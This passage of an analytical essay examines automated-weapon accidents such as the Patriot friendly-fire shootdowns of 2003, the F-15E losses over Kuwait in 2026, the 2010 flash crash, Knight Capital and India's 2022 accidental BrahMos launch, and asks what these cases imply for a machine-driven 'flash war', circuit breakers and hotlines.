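| Semi-automatic mode | The battery cannot fire | The battery fires if an operator authorises it |
| Automatic mode | The battery cannot fire | The battery fires unless an operator halts it |

On 2 April, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. At battalion headquarters, the tactical director, who oversaw several batteries, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director meant only to prepare the launchers. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the first launcher to become available fired. The director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot in the rush.

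The interceptor was a PAC-3, a new type that switches on its own seeker as it nears the target and destroys the target by colliding with it. The seeker searched for the ballistic missile but found White's jet instead. Hawley doubts that the launch crew was ever certain it had engaged an F/A-18.

Investigators attributed the false missile to electromagnetic interference. The physicist Theodore Postol suggested a mechanism in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*. A radar calculates an object's distance from the time its pulse takes to return. If two similar radars follow the same aircraft, one may mistake an echo of the other's pulse for its own. A timing error of 100 microseconds puts a "ghost" about 15 kilometres from the real aircraft. In Postol's account, the software could then classify the ghost as a ballistic missile.

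### Why standby failed as a safeguard

Standby kept the launchers from firing, but the computer still controlled the decision to fire. Once the software had classified the false track as a ballistic missile, it needed only a ready launcher. The order to ready one therefore also allowed the computer to fire it, although the person who gave the order meant only to prepare the weapon.

The order to ready the launchers was also a natural one, because a ballistic missile arrives so quickly that a director who studied the track first might have had no time left to shoot. Anyone who wanted to check the track again and still have a chance of hitting the missile would have been tempted to ready the launchers while checking. The precaution was therefore most likely to fail when a warning seemed urgent, which was when commanders needed it.

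According to Hawley's article *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), the Army later replaced standby with a setting called Weapon Safe. Like standby, Weapon Safe prevents automatic fire, but an operator must explicitly consent before the battery engages a target, so preparing a launcher is no longer enough to fire it. This brings back some of the delay that the Army had adopted automatic mode to avoid.

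An Army board found that there had been enough evidence after the launch to abort the missile, and it recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley thought this was hindsight. According to a Washington Post article in the AI Incident Database, the military took more than 20 months to release its report on White's death, and the report attributed the accident to operators at two batteries. White's father, who had flown in combat in Vietnam, said he did not hold the young soldiers responsible.

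The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, had already gone further and forbidden the batteries to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that such permission would often come too late against a ballistic missile, so the order in effect took Patriot out of the war. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. The episode shows that a military can slow down an automated weapon at short notice when it wants to, though the Air Force might have hesitated if Iraq had still been firing Scuds.

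### What the investigations found

The Defense Science Board considered Patriot's record against missiles a substantial success. Eight of its nine engagements had succeeded, and the ninth probably had too. The board blamed the mistaken shootdowns on several weaknesses. The encrypted form of IFF had performed badly in many earlier exercises, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had mustered the will to fix it. Data passed so poorly between Patriot, Aegis and the Air Force's radar planes that a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic way of operating would have suited a heavy missile attack, but it was poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more control.

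Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, had asked how to make crews vigilant at the right moment when their work was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team traced the problem to designers who automated whatever they could and left the rest to people, without checking whether people could do it. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified targets, but the developers did not fully correct the fault and the Army did not teach crews about it. Training consisted largely of what the Army's own board called "rote drills", and the board thought Patriot "too lethal" for crews trained to such a limited standard.

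Hawley thinks better training would help but doubts that it can solve the problem. People are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right and then taking over in seconds when it is wrong. American rules had long required "positive human control" of such systems without defining it, and he found that developers were satisfied with little more than "a warm body" at the controls. He does not argue that armies should give up automation, because he thinks a large salvo of ballistic missiles would overwhelm operators who insisted on approving every shot.

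Sources disagree about how often Patriot went wrong, mainly because they count different things. Hawley counts 11 engagements by American units, nine of Iraqi missiles and two of friendly aircraft, which gives an error rate of 18 per cent. *Machine Failing* adds the F-16 incident, for a total of 12 engagements and an error rate of 25 per cent, although in that incident the aircraft fired and Patriot did not. Both rates measure how often an engagement was a mistake, not how much danger a pilot faced. If each of about 60 batteries could have observed each of the 41,000 flights, there were nearly 2.5 million opportunities for a mistaken shot, and Patriot took two. The Defense Science Board made the same point more loosely, noting that failures of very low probability were enough to cause these deaths.

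### Which theory fits

Hawley calls the shootdowns "normal accidents" in Perrow's sense. The term fits the loss of the F/A-18 well. Two radars together apparently produced a false missile track, and a rule that commanders had introduced to prevent an accident helped to cause one, as Perrow warned extra safety devices could. The loss of the Tornado also required several failures at once, but most of them were mundane. A delivery was late, nobody had loaded some codes, and the criteria for recognising a missile were too broad. Hawley maintains that specialists can predict the kinds of error that automation will cause, though not when they will happen. One of the Army's investigators told him that his 1992 paper had predicted everything that went wrong with Patriot.

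High reliability theorists would emphasise the crews. Hawley says that Patriot units did not meet the standard of a high reliability organisation in 2003 or 2017, partly because the Army moved soldiers to other jobs before they became experts. In *Machine Failing*, Ding replies that even experienced operators would have had too little time and information to overrule the software. The British inquiry's findings on the Tornado weaken this reply, because the crew needed only a reason to wait, not new information. Knowing how easily the software mistook aircraft for missiles might have given the crew that reason.

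That known fault is also the best evidence for Ding's theory of software development. As the theory predicts, users discovered the problem in testing, and it was still present during the war. Ding is less persuasive when he attributes the identification failures to technology from Raytheon, Patriot's main contractor. The British inquiry found that the battery's encrypted IFF equipment was working when it queried the Tornado, and that the fault lay in the aircraft. The Army could also have warned its crews without a contractor's help. On this evidence, poor development and poor training together explain the Tornado shootdown better than Perrow's account does, though his account better explains the loss of the F/A-18.

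### Borrowing from Aegis

As a remedy, the Army planned to move engagement decisions from the two people in a Patriot battery's van to a new fire coordination centre at battalion headquarters, which Hawley compares to the combat information centre of a Navy Aegis cruiser. The change was meant to give the people making the decisions a fuller picture of the air around them, provided that they could still act in time. In an operational test in 2006, however, errors like those of 2003 kept recurring, which Hawley blamed on inadequate training.

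The comparison should have made the Army cautious as well as hopeful, because the *Vincennes* had the same kind of room when it shot down an airliner. Hawley reviewed some 20 years of reports on how soldiers worked with Patriot and found no mention of the airliner, though human factors specialists had discussed it widely and the ship's system worked in similar ways to Patriot.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait, 2026

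On the morning of 2 March 2026, the third day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM, the American command for the Middle East, said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake. To people who remembered the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, this sounded like another failure of ground-based missiles.

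Within a day or so, a different explanation emerged. *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, cited people familiar with the incident who said the leading suspect was at least one Kuwaiti fighter. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* described a single jet that may have launched three missiles while responding to Iranian drones. If so, the pilot had two chances to reconsider and did not correct the error. A former American fighter pilot told the magazine that a pilot should first query an unknown aircraft by IFF and, if there is no friendly reply, go and look at it. He added that an F-15E is hard to mistake for an Iranian aircraft.

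The official cause remains unsettled. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury*, which covers losses into September 2026, still relies on CENTCOM's statement from March, as does *Why modern militaries still shoot down their own aircraft* (Abraham, 2026), published in December. In June, Iranian state television interviewed pilots who said that they had flown two F-5 fighters into Kuwait to attack an American camp, and that their intrusion caused the confusion (Binnie, 2026, *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*). The pilots had an obvious interest in taking the credit. Still, Kuwaiti forces had good reason to be nervous, because an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers in the country the day before the shootdowns.

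If the reports about the fighter are right, a pilot who could have flown closer to look brought down more friendly aircraft in one morning than Patriot did in the whole invasion of Iraq. Automation is therefore not always to blame when an automated weapon hits friendly forces. Some of the conditions in Kuwait resembled those of 2003: a crowded sky, an enemy who really was attacking, and people who expected the next object to be hostile. Automation's own contribution in 2003 was limited to reporting a missile that did not exist and launching when the order was only to prepare.

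This contrast is limited because a fighter pilot also depends on radar and identification software, and nobody has published an account of how the Kuwaiti pilot came to fire, if a Kuwaiti pilot did. There is also no count of the friendly aircraft that Kuwaiti pilots correctly left alone, so it is impossible to tell whether they or Patriot crews are more prone to error. In a more recent loss, on 4 December 2026, an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to a preliminary finding quoted by Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*. CENTCOM has not yet explained how that happened.

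### The four questions

Patriot crews had very little time to correct the errors of 2003. Even on the British estimate, the crew that shot down the Tornado had one minute, with what appeared to be a missile heading toward them. This supports the argument about machine speed more strongly than either Aegis case does. It is not conclusive, because the software would probably have corrected itself if the crew had waited, and the Army had taught them not to wait.

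The danger to the Tornado was foreseeable because tests had exposed it. The sequence of events that destroyed the F/A-18 was harder to foresee in detail, but someone could have found the flaw in the standby rule without testing, by asking what an automatic battery would do when its launchers became ready.

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could have stopped the engagement by not firing. On 2 April, the tactical director had the authority to withhold the order and could in principle have had the missile aborted, but did not realise that the order would launch it. A person with a veto can fail to use it because they are mistaken about the state the machine is in.

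None of the three incidents widened the war. Britain investigated alongside the United States, and the incidents gave Iraq no attack to misread. Kuwait acknowledged its mistake in 2026, and CENTCOM thanked Kuwaiti forces for their help. Allies can call each other after an accident and have good reason to believe the explanation. But the F-16 pilot fired because a hostile radar appeared to have locked on and there was no time to ask.

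## The stock market crash of May 2010 as a model for war between machines

A flash war would require automated systems with rival owners to react to each other. This did not happen in any of the accidents with early-warning computers, Aegis or Patriot. In most of them, a machine misled its own operators. The closest to an exchange was between a Patriot radar and an American F-16, and it ended after the human pilot fired one shot. In financial markets, programs with competing owners react to one another constantly. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5 to 6 per cent in less than five minutes and regained most of the loss in the next fifteen. This "flash crash" is the usual model for a flash war.

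### What happened on 6 May

The crash began in E-mini futures, contracts traded in Chicago whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Prices had been falling all day, partly because of bad economic news from Europe. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes at length from a joint report by the staffs of two federal regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to the report, a mutual fund company wanted to protect its shares against further losses, so it used a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

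Some of the times below come from another study, *The Flash Crash*, by Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), who examined the orders to the millisecond. All times are p.m., New York time.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund's program starts selling |
| 2:42 | The E-mini begins an abrupt fall of nearly 5 per cent |
| 2:45:28 | The Chicago exchange's computers pause E-mini trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon starts to rise |
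| 2:49 | Shares in Accenture, a consulting firm, sell for one cent, down from $39.98 three minutes earlier |
| 2:50 | Accenture is back at $39.51 |
| 2:55 to 3:08 | The E-mini returns to about its earlier level (sources differ on when) |

High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within seconds, bought many of the fund's contracts at first. Kirilenko and colleagues identified 16 such accounts, which did more than a quarter of the day's E-mini trading but never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them. In much of their trading, they were therefore passing contracts on, often to one another. Shortly before the pause they sold about 2,000 contracts aggressively, and the price dropped further. By 2:45:28, the remaining offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day.

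Other traders bought cheap futures and sold shares at the same time, which spread the fall to the stock market. Many shares kept falling after the futures had begun to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent above or below those at 2:40.

### The dispute over the cause

The regulators blamed the fund's large order, which arrived when traders were already nervous and buyers were scarce. The order could also have interacted badly with the high-frequency programs. Suppose 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, so the fund's program sells 9% of that number, or 900, in the next. If the high-frequency traders then resell the same contracts to one another until the volume reaches 50,000, the program sells 4,500, although no new buyers have appeared. The programs together push the price down, even though each does what its owner intended.

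CME Group (2010), which owns the Chicago exchange, disputed the emphasis on the fund. It pointed out that the fund made less than 5 per cent of the sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, and did more than half of its selling while the market was rising again. CME had an interest in defending a customer and its own market, but these figures count against a simple feedback explanation, because the fund's program was supposed to supply 9 per cent of the volume and was falling behind that target. The program may still have started the fall, since it had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45.

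The high-frequency traders' programs did not malfunction either. Kirilenko and colleagues compared the second-by-second relation between prices and these traders' holdings on 6 May with the three previous days, and found that it did not change during the crash. The amount of selling did change. Long-term investors were trying to sell about 30,000 more contracts than other long-term investors wanted to buy, whereas all the short-term intermediaries together never held as many as 6,000. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, by an army officer and two academics, calls high-frequency algorithms the "primary drivers" of the crash, which is more than this evidence supports. But the finding is not reassuring for armed forces, because an army could test each of its systems thoroughly, find nothing wrong, and still not know how they would behave under a load that none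 of them had been under before.

In 2015 the American government also blamed Navinder Sarao, a trader in London. His program placed four to six very large sell orders a little above the market price and kept moving them so that nobody could accept them. He wanted other traders to think prices were about to fall. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), these orders made up 20 to 29 per cent of the sell orders on display that day, and Sarao admitted that they had contributed to an extreme imbalance. Aldrich and his co-authors think it highly unlikely that he caused the crash. They found that orders so far from the current price had little or no effect on later prices. He also cancelled his orders at 2:40, before the steepest fall began.

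Another explanation concerns the links between markets. Bart Yueshen, who studied the crash with Albert Menkveld, writes in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that prices for the same shares on different exchanges drifted apart just before the crash, and that the shares whose prices diverged first also crashed first. He thinks the true cause is still unknown. These accounts are partly compatible, since a big order does more damage in a market that is cut off from buyers elsewhere. Even so, researchers with a record of every order cannot agree on what happened. After a clash between two armies' machines, each government would have only its own records, and perhaps only minutes to interpret them.

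### Knight Capital

A program can also do great harm without interacting with a rival's. In late July 2012, Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, installed new code incorrectly. When the market opened on 1 August, some customers' orders triggered a defective function that had been in the firm's software for years. According to the SEC (2013), the software could no longer detect when it had filled an order. In 45 minutes it sent out more than 4 million orders, about 1,500 a second, while trying to fill 212. Knight lost over $460 million and came close to bankruptcy, as the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reported. Before the market opened, its systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error, but the emails were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. Knight had no check that compared outgoing orders with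 incoming ones, and too little written guidance for such an emergency. An intercontinental missile takes less than 45 minutes to arrive, so Knight's problem was more a lack of preparation than a shortage of time.

### Circuit breakers

American exchanges adopted market-wide halts in 1988, after the crash of October 1987. In May 2010 a halt required a fall of at least 10 per cent in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, and the flash crash fell just short of that. The five-second pause came from a separate safeguard at the Chicago exchange, which stops trading when automatic sell orders are about to push the price out of a set range. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders but not trade. The exchange then held an auction to find a new starting price.

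Regulators have since approved tighter rules for shares. All trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent in a day, and again at 13 per cent, unless it is nearly closing time. At 20 per cent it stops until the next day. Individual shares have limits too. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Plan and Circuit Breakers Approved* (2012), most large companies' shares may not trade more than 5 per cent above or below a reference price. If offers stay at the edge of that band for more than 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes.

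The market-wide halts were triggered four times in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. On 16 March, the index fell past the 7 per cent threshold one second after the market opened, and it ended the day down 12 per cent. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concluded that the halts seemed to have calmed the market without causing harm. The group consisted of the exchanges and the industry's own regulator, with advisers from trading firms, so it was judging its members' rules. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, written outside the group, found that prices swung more just after trading resumed, but that the halts helped on the whole, especially by bringing buyers back to the shares that had fallen most. *Circuit Breakers and Market Quality* looked for a "magnet effect", in which traders rush to sell before a halt they see coming,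 and found that traders held back instead.

All of these findings come from the same ten days, when people had good reason to sell. They show that a halt is fairly harmless, but not that it can break a spiral between programs. The best evidence for that is still the five-second pause in 2010. CME credits the pause with the recovery, and the timing fits. Aldrich and his co-authors suggest another explanation that fits nearly as well. As the crash began, reports of some trades in a major share fund started to arrive late, so traders were seeing stale prices. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reporting system began to label these trades as late, and the market turned at about that moment. Aldrich's team calls this explanation preliminary and allows that the pause may have been necessary but not sufficient. Flash crashes have also continued. In 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter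 account to report explosions at the White House, and prices plunged until traders learned that the report was false.

### How war differs from a market

Physical limits make war safer than a market in one respect. Knight's software could send four million orders without running out, but a warship has to stop after about a hundred missiles, and each takes time to reach its target. Rules of engagement also add delay, because they usually require some sign of hostile intent before anyone fires. The fund's program had no comparable rule and sold regardless of price.

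Switching off the machines would also affect a war differently. A market needs buyers, so traders who switched off their programs in alarm would have made the crash worse, whereas two armies that switched off their attacking drones would stop the fighting. More than 15,000 accounts traded the E-mini that week, but a military clash may involve only two governments, each with the authority to call off its own side. That authority helps only if the order reaches the machines in time and neither government fears that the other will keep fighting.

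Other differences make war more dangerous. The market recovered within minutes partly because falling prices attract bargain hunters. A sinking ship attracts no one with an interest in restoring calm, and it gives its owner a motive to retaliate. Exchanges could also cancel the most absurd trades afterwards, whereas the deaths of a crew in a missile strike cannot be reversed. Some financial losses did remain, and Yueshen estimates that the crash cost the fund between $98.6 million and $229.8 million.

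Traders also shared the same information about the latest price and the nearest offers, and a 90-second delay in part of it may have been enough to frighten buyers away. Opposing armed forces start with separate information and try to corrupt each other's. Above all, the exchange could stop every trading program at once without asking permission, and no trader lost an advantage by stopping because nobody else could trade either.

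The flash crash is most comparable to electronic and cyber warfare, where actions are fast and cheap and much of the damage is easier to undo. A spiral of jamming might end as the flash crash did, after a quarter of an hour and without casualties, unless it disrupted a missile warning system. A spiral involving drones and missiles would be slower and shorter, but its effects would be permanent. A war is therefore less likely to go from first shot to catastrophe within minutes than the flash crash suggests. It is easier to imagine a brief exchange that kills people and leaves two governments to decide how to respond.

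### Military circuit breakers

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law article proposes a treaty to supply the missing safeguard. Governments would agree on an "escalation metric" based on factors such as the number of combatants, the spread of the fighting and the variety of weapons used. Every military AI system would contain a circuit breaker, and if the metric rose too fast, all of them would pause or scale back offensive action. Surveillance would continue so that commanders could use the time to find out what was happening. The article cites the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons as evidence that governments can police such an agreement, and suggests that the Pentagon begin by testing the idea in simulations.

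It also admits two difficulties. Combat has no central authority to trigger the circuit breaker, and an aggressor might take what it wanted while staying below the threshold. To address the second, it proposes designing the metric to register subtler forms of aggression as well, and letting defenders respond in proportion. It concedes that defenders might still suffer short-term defeats, but argues that the risk is worth taking to keep a skirmish from becoming a wider war. Few governments would accept that risk, least of all one with a stronger neighbour. Measurement is another problem. One company calculates the S&P 500 from public prices, but each army would calculate the escalation metric from its own sensors, and the two results could differ just when agreement mattered most. Even if they matched, a commander who saw the pause coming might attack before it began. The absence of a magnet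 effect among traders in 2020 offers little reassurance, because a trader who waits out a halt does not risk being bombed when it ends.

A military pause would also have to be longer than the one in Chicago. Five seconds may have been enough there because programs only had to enter new orders, and nobody had to understand the crash before trading resumed. Officers working out whether an attack was real, and ministers telephoning their counterparts, would want at least the 15 minutes that share traders now get. An army that stopped for that long while its enemy kept firing could lose the battle, so a circuit breaker meant to stop rival systems from interacting has to bind both sides. Both would also have to trust that it worked. Exchanges and trading firms test their halts together four times a year, but rival armies would find it hard to do the same without revealing how their systems behave.

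Rivals have sometimes agreed on rules for dangerous encounters, so a treaty is possible, but an army can also reduce some of the risk alone. Knight needed no one's consent to install a check that would stop its software when it was sending out far more orders than it received. An army could likewise limit how many shots a system may fire before an officer looks at the results. It could also let a ship's defences destroy incoming missiles automatically but require a person to approve any strike on whoever launched them. The ship would still be protected, and its side would not escalate automatically. Defensive fire could still cause accidents, since the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado believed they were defending themselves.

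### The four questions

People had almost no time to correct the flash crash. The steepest fall lasted three and a half minutes, less than the five minutes officers needed in the hypothetical flash war, and a computer ordered the pause in trading. Knight Capital, by contrast, had time to intervene but wasted it. The flash crash supports the premise about speed better than any of the military accidents does.

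Economists had already shown in theory that a large enough sale could crash a market without any bad news. But Aldrich and his co-authors argue that no trader that afternoon, including Sarao, could have foreseen the effect of any particular order. The crash fits Perrow's account well, and Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* compares modern markets to a nuclear power plant for the same reason. Knight's failure was much more ordinary, because the firm had left faulty code in place and tested its changes badly.

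The Chicago exchange stopped trading in the E-mini, which no single trader could have done. An army facing another army's machines would be in the trader's position.

A market cannot escalate in the military sense, so the fourth question becomes whether the trouble spread. Within minutes it spread from one futures contract to hundreds of shares and funds, and it kept spreading after trading paused in the original market. None of the military accidents set off such a chain reaction. The market's chain reaction also ended in less than an hour, in a system where almost everyone stood to gain from a return to normal prices.

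## India's accidental missile launch in 2022 and whether accidents cause wars

Most of the military errors in the earlier cases either stayed inside one country's command posts or hit friendly forces. The main exception was in 1988, when the *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and Iran did not openly retaliate. On 9 March 2022, the Indian Air Force accidentally fired a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile that India developed with Russia, into Pakistan. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and they had come close to a wider war in 2019. The launch is therefore an unusually direct test of whether an adversary will respond to an error with force.

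### The flight and Pakistan's response

The Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* (2022) reconstructs the missile's flight, mostly from a Pakistani military briefing that Dawn (2022) also reported. Times are in Pakistan Standard Time.

| Date and time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 March, 6:43 p.m. | Pakistan's air defence detects a fast object 104 km inside India |
| 6:46 p.m. | The object, which has turned north-west, crosses the border |
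| 6:50 p.m. | It crashes near the town of Mian Channu, damaging property but hurting nobody |
| 10 March | Pakistan's military announces the intrusion and asks India to explain |
| 11 March | India admits an accidental launch |
| 14 March, 1 p.m. | Pakistan's front-line air bases end their alert |
| 23 August | India dismisses three officers |

The missile covered 124 km inside Pakistan in 3 minutes and 44 seconds, an average of about 2,000 km/h. This is well below the Mach 2.5 to 3 that Pakistan's air force reported, so either the missile slowed as it fell or some of the figures are wrong. Indian officials disputed the track, saying the missile was launched near Ambala, about 175 km from where Pakistan first detected it. At the reported speed, it would have taken three or four minutes to fly that far, so Pakistan probably missed the start of a flight that lasted about ten minutes.

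Pakistan did not try to shoot the missile down. Its officers said that peacetime procedures differ from wartime ones. Pakistan grounded all military and civilian aircraft for nearly six hours and put strike aircraft on high alert, according to Indian press reports that the Federation of American Scientists cites. Bloomberg's *Errant Indian Missile Nearly Led to Pakistan Retaliatory Strike* (2022) cites unnamed sources who said that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile at India but held back because an initial assessment indicated that something was wrong.

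There is stronger evidence for the alert than for the planned strike. Nobody has confirmed Bloomberg's account on the record, and it suits Pakistan, because it could make the country look both ready and restrained. The Wire reported that a lawyer for India's government told a court in 2023 that the accident "could have led to a situation of war", but he was defending the dismissal of one of the officers and had reason to stress how serious it was.

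### What India's inquiry found

India at first blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance, according to DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022). By August, the air force was blaming three officers for departing from standard procedures, as DW's *India fires officers for Pakistan missile mishap* (2022) reported.

One of the three, Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma, challenged his dismissal, and the court papers contain most of what is publicly known about the cause. The air force's reply, reported by The Economic Times, says a convoy of missile launchers was about to move as part of an inspection. The crew should first have detached the "combat connectors" joining each missile to a junction box on the launcher, but left them attached. The officer commanding a launcher then fired a live missile. The air force says others in the crew knew about the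 connectors and failed to intervene. Sharma says two other officers overrode pop-up safety warnings and ignored a bright red notice about the danger of firing a live weapon. The air force rejects his allegations against the more senior of the two.

The Week's *Firing of Brahmos missile to Pakistan* (2024) describes a later filing in which Sharma says the procedures did not make clear who had to detach the connectors after a check of the missiles. He also says that his commanding officer had briefed the team on a mission with one missile, and that an altered mission with three was then demonstrated to an air commodore without Sharma being told. If the two sides' accounts are both roughly right, someone demonstrated the steps of a launch while the launcher was still connected to live missiles. An officer made a similar mistake with the Patriot batteries near Karbala in 2003, when an order meant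 only to prepare a launcher caused it to fire.

Sharma wants his job back, and India had its own reasons to blame individuals. In January 2022 it had agreed to sell BrahMos missiles to the Philippines for about $375 million, and the Federation of American Scientists points out that a technical fault could have put off other buyers. Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs accused India of hiding "systemic loopholes" behind human error. In *India’s Inadvertent Missile Launch Underscores the Risk of Accidental Nuclear Warfare*, Mian and Ramana conclude, much as Perrow does, that complex technology run by overconfident organisations can cause disasters in unexpected ways. But the accident described in court was fairly simple, in that someone left a cable attached and the crew went ahead anyway.

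AI played no part in the launch, which resulted from human and procedural failures. The vehicle that fired the missile is called a Mobile Autonomous Launcher because it can fire without outside equipment. The accident therefore offers no evidence about how often AI would cause a mistaken launch. It is still useful evidence about what happens after one, because Pakistan's radar operators saw only a fast object coming from India and would have seen the same thing if software had fired it.

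### Whether wars start by accident

Political scientists disagree about whether an accident has ever caused a war. In *The problem with accidental war*, Quackenbush (2023) defines accidental war as a crisis that escalates into war without anyone deciding to fight. He finds a lack of such wars and argues that even the First World War, the usual example, resulted from deliberate choices.

Andrew Szarejko reached the opposite conclusion in *Do Accidental Wars Happen?* (2021). He studied three nineteenth-century wars between the United States and Native nations: the Black Hawk War, the Cayuse War and the Hualapai War. Fighting in the Black Hawk War began in May 1832, when Illinois militiamen attacked men the Sauk leader Black Hawk had sent under a white flag. *Accidents and Escalation in a Cyber Age* (Szarejko and Arquilla, 2021) adds two larger examples from Scott Sagan. A false warning of a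 French invasion helped to start the Seven Years' War, and Japanese officers invaded Manchuria in 1931 against the wishes of their civilian government.

Much of the disagreement comes from how accidental war is defined. If an army fires by mistake and its enemy decides to retaliate, Quackenbush can call the resulting war deliberate and Szarejko can call it accidental. Kapitonenko questions whether wars divide neatly into the two kinds. Szarejko's looser definition is the relevant one for the argument about AI, because the argument's last premise requires only that an adversary respond to an error, even if the response is entirely deliberate.

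Szarejko's cases show that accidents can start wars, but they are a poor guide to how often one would do so between modern rivals. Settlers wanted Native land, and the United States was much stronger, so it had little to fear from a fight. The officers in Manchuria wanted a war and kept pushing for one, whereas a drone malfunction is not a deliberate attempt to start one. In such cases, an accident or unauthorised act sets off a conflict that powerful people already had reasons to want. India and Pakistan had many grievances in March 2022, but neither government wanted a war at the time.

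Dan Reiter (1995) studied pre-emptive wars, in which a government attacks because it believes its enemy is about to. A false alarm would be most likely to cause this kind of war. According to the Carnegie Council, he counted only three in a century: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea, and Israel's attack on its neighbours in 1967. Preventive wars, which governments start to head off a more distant danger, are much more common. Reiter's count is good evidence that fear of an imminent attack seldom leads a government to attack first. It is less reassuring about a conflict already under way, because China's intervention widened an existing war and a count of wars leaves out smaller steps, such as a single retaliatory strike.

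Other scholars put more weight on near misses. Szarejko and Arquilla describe an American destroyer that dropped training depth charges on a Soviet submarine during the Cuban Missile Crisis. The submarine's captain reportedly thought war might already have begun and came close to firing a nuclear torpedo. The BrahMos launch also had a precedent. In September 1986, a Soviet missile flew far off course and came down in China, another nuclear power, and that accident did not start a war either.

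### How far the record can reassure

There have been too few comparable accidents to estimate confidently how often they lead to war. Suppose historians could list ten in which one armed rival hit or seriously alarmed another, and none led to war. Even if each had carried a 10 per cent chance of war, all ten would have ended peacefully about 35 per cent of the time. The overall risk also grows with the number of accidents. If each carried only a 1 per cent chance of war, a war would be more likely than not after 69 accidents. If AI made accidents much more frequent, war could become a serious danger even if governments responded to each accident as they do now.

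The record also suffers from survivorship bias. If an accident had caused a full nuclear war, few scholars would be left to study it, so the history of nuclear rivals was almost bound to look reassuring. Governments also conceal smaller incidents, as the Soviet Union did for about ten years with its false alarm of 1983. If other near misses remain undiscovered, accidents are more common than the record suggests, but people have also kept more of them from escalating.

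More importantly for the argument about AI, the adversary usually had time to wait. Iran had days to decide how to respond to the loss of its airliner, and Pakistan could assess the crash site before deciding whether to strike. Neither case shows what a government would do if it believed it would lose its own weapons by waiting even a few minutes.

### What gave Pakistan time

Indian officers never called Pakistan about the launch, according to Pakistani officials, and India said nothing in public for two days. In a list of questions published by Dawn, Pakistan's foreign ministry asked why India had waited and whether "rogue elements" had been in control of the missile.

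Pakistan had some reason for patience because the missile was alone, carried no warhead and hit nothing of military value. Stanislav Petrov had likewise doubted in 1983 that a real attack would begin with so few missiles. Indian defence sources suggested that the missile had followed a wartime path but that "certain factors" kept it away from any stored target. If so, a precaution taken before the launch may have mattered more than anything India did after it. Pakistan's government would have found restraint harder to defend at home if the missile had killed even one person.

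Pakistan also lost nothing by taking time to assess the wreckage, because it could have retaliated just as effectively the next day. During a crisis, the same missile might have looked like the first of many. In May 2025, India and Pakistan fought for four days, and India reportedly fired BrahMos missiles at Pakistani air bases. An accidental launch that week would have been very hard to tell from an attack.

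People also made the decision, and could change their minds as they learned more. If Pakistan had instead allowed a computer to strike back at the launch site of any missile that crossed the border, the computer could have fired at 6:46 p.m., nearly four minutes before the missile landed and anyone had a chance to see that it was unarmed. The computer might also have hit the wrong place, since Pakistan traced the missile to the area around Sirsa and India says it came from near Ambala.

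Armed forces can lose this kind of time without adopting AI. The Federation of American Scientists notes that India increasingly stores missiles in sealed tubes with their warheads attached, and that former officials have said it could fire some nuclear weapons within minutes or even seconds. If Pakistan fears losing its own weapons to a sudden strike, it has a reason to shorten its procedures too. Either country would then have less time to decide how to respond to a mistaken launch by the other, whether a person or a program had caused it.

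### Hotlines

India and Pakistan already had a hotline between senior army officers, but India did not use it, according to NDTV's *Indian Missile Accident Nearly Led to Pak Retaliation*, which relays Bloomberg's report. The hotline was meant to reduce miscalculation, South Asian Voices notes. One possible obstacle is that the missile belonged to the air force and the hotline to the army, so the news would have had to pass between services. Another is embarrassment. The equipment works, and officers used the hotline to arrange the ceasefire in May 2025.

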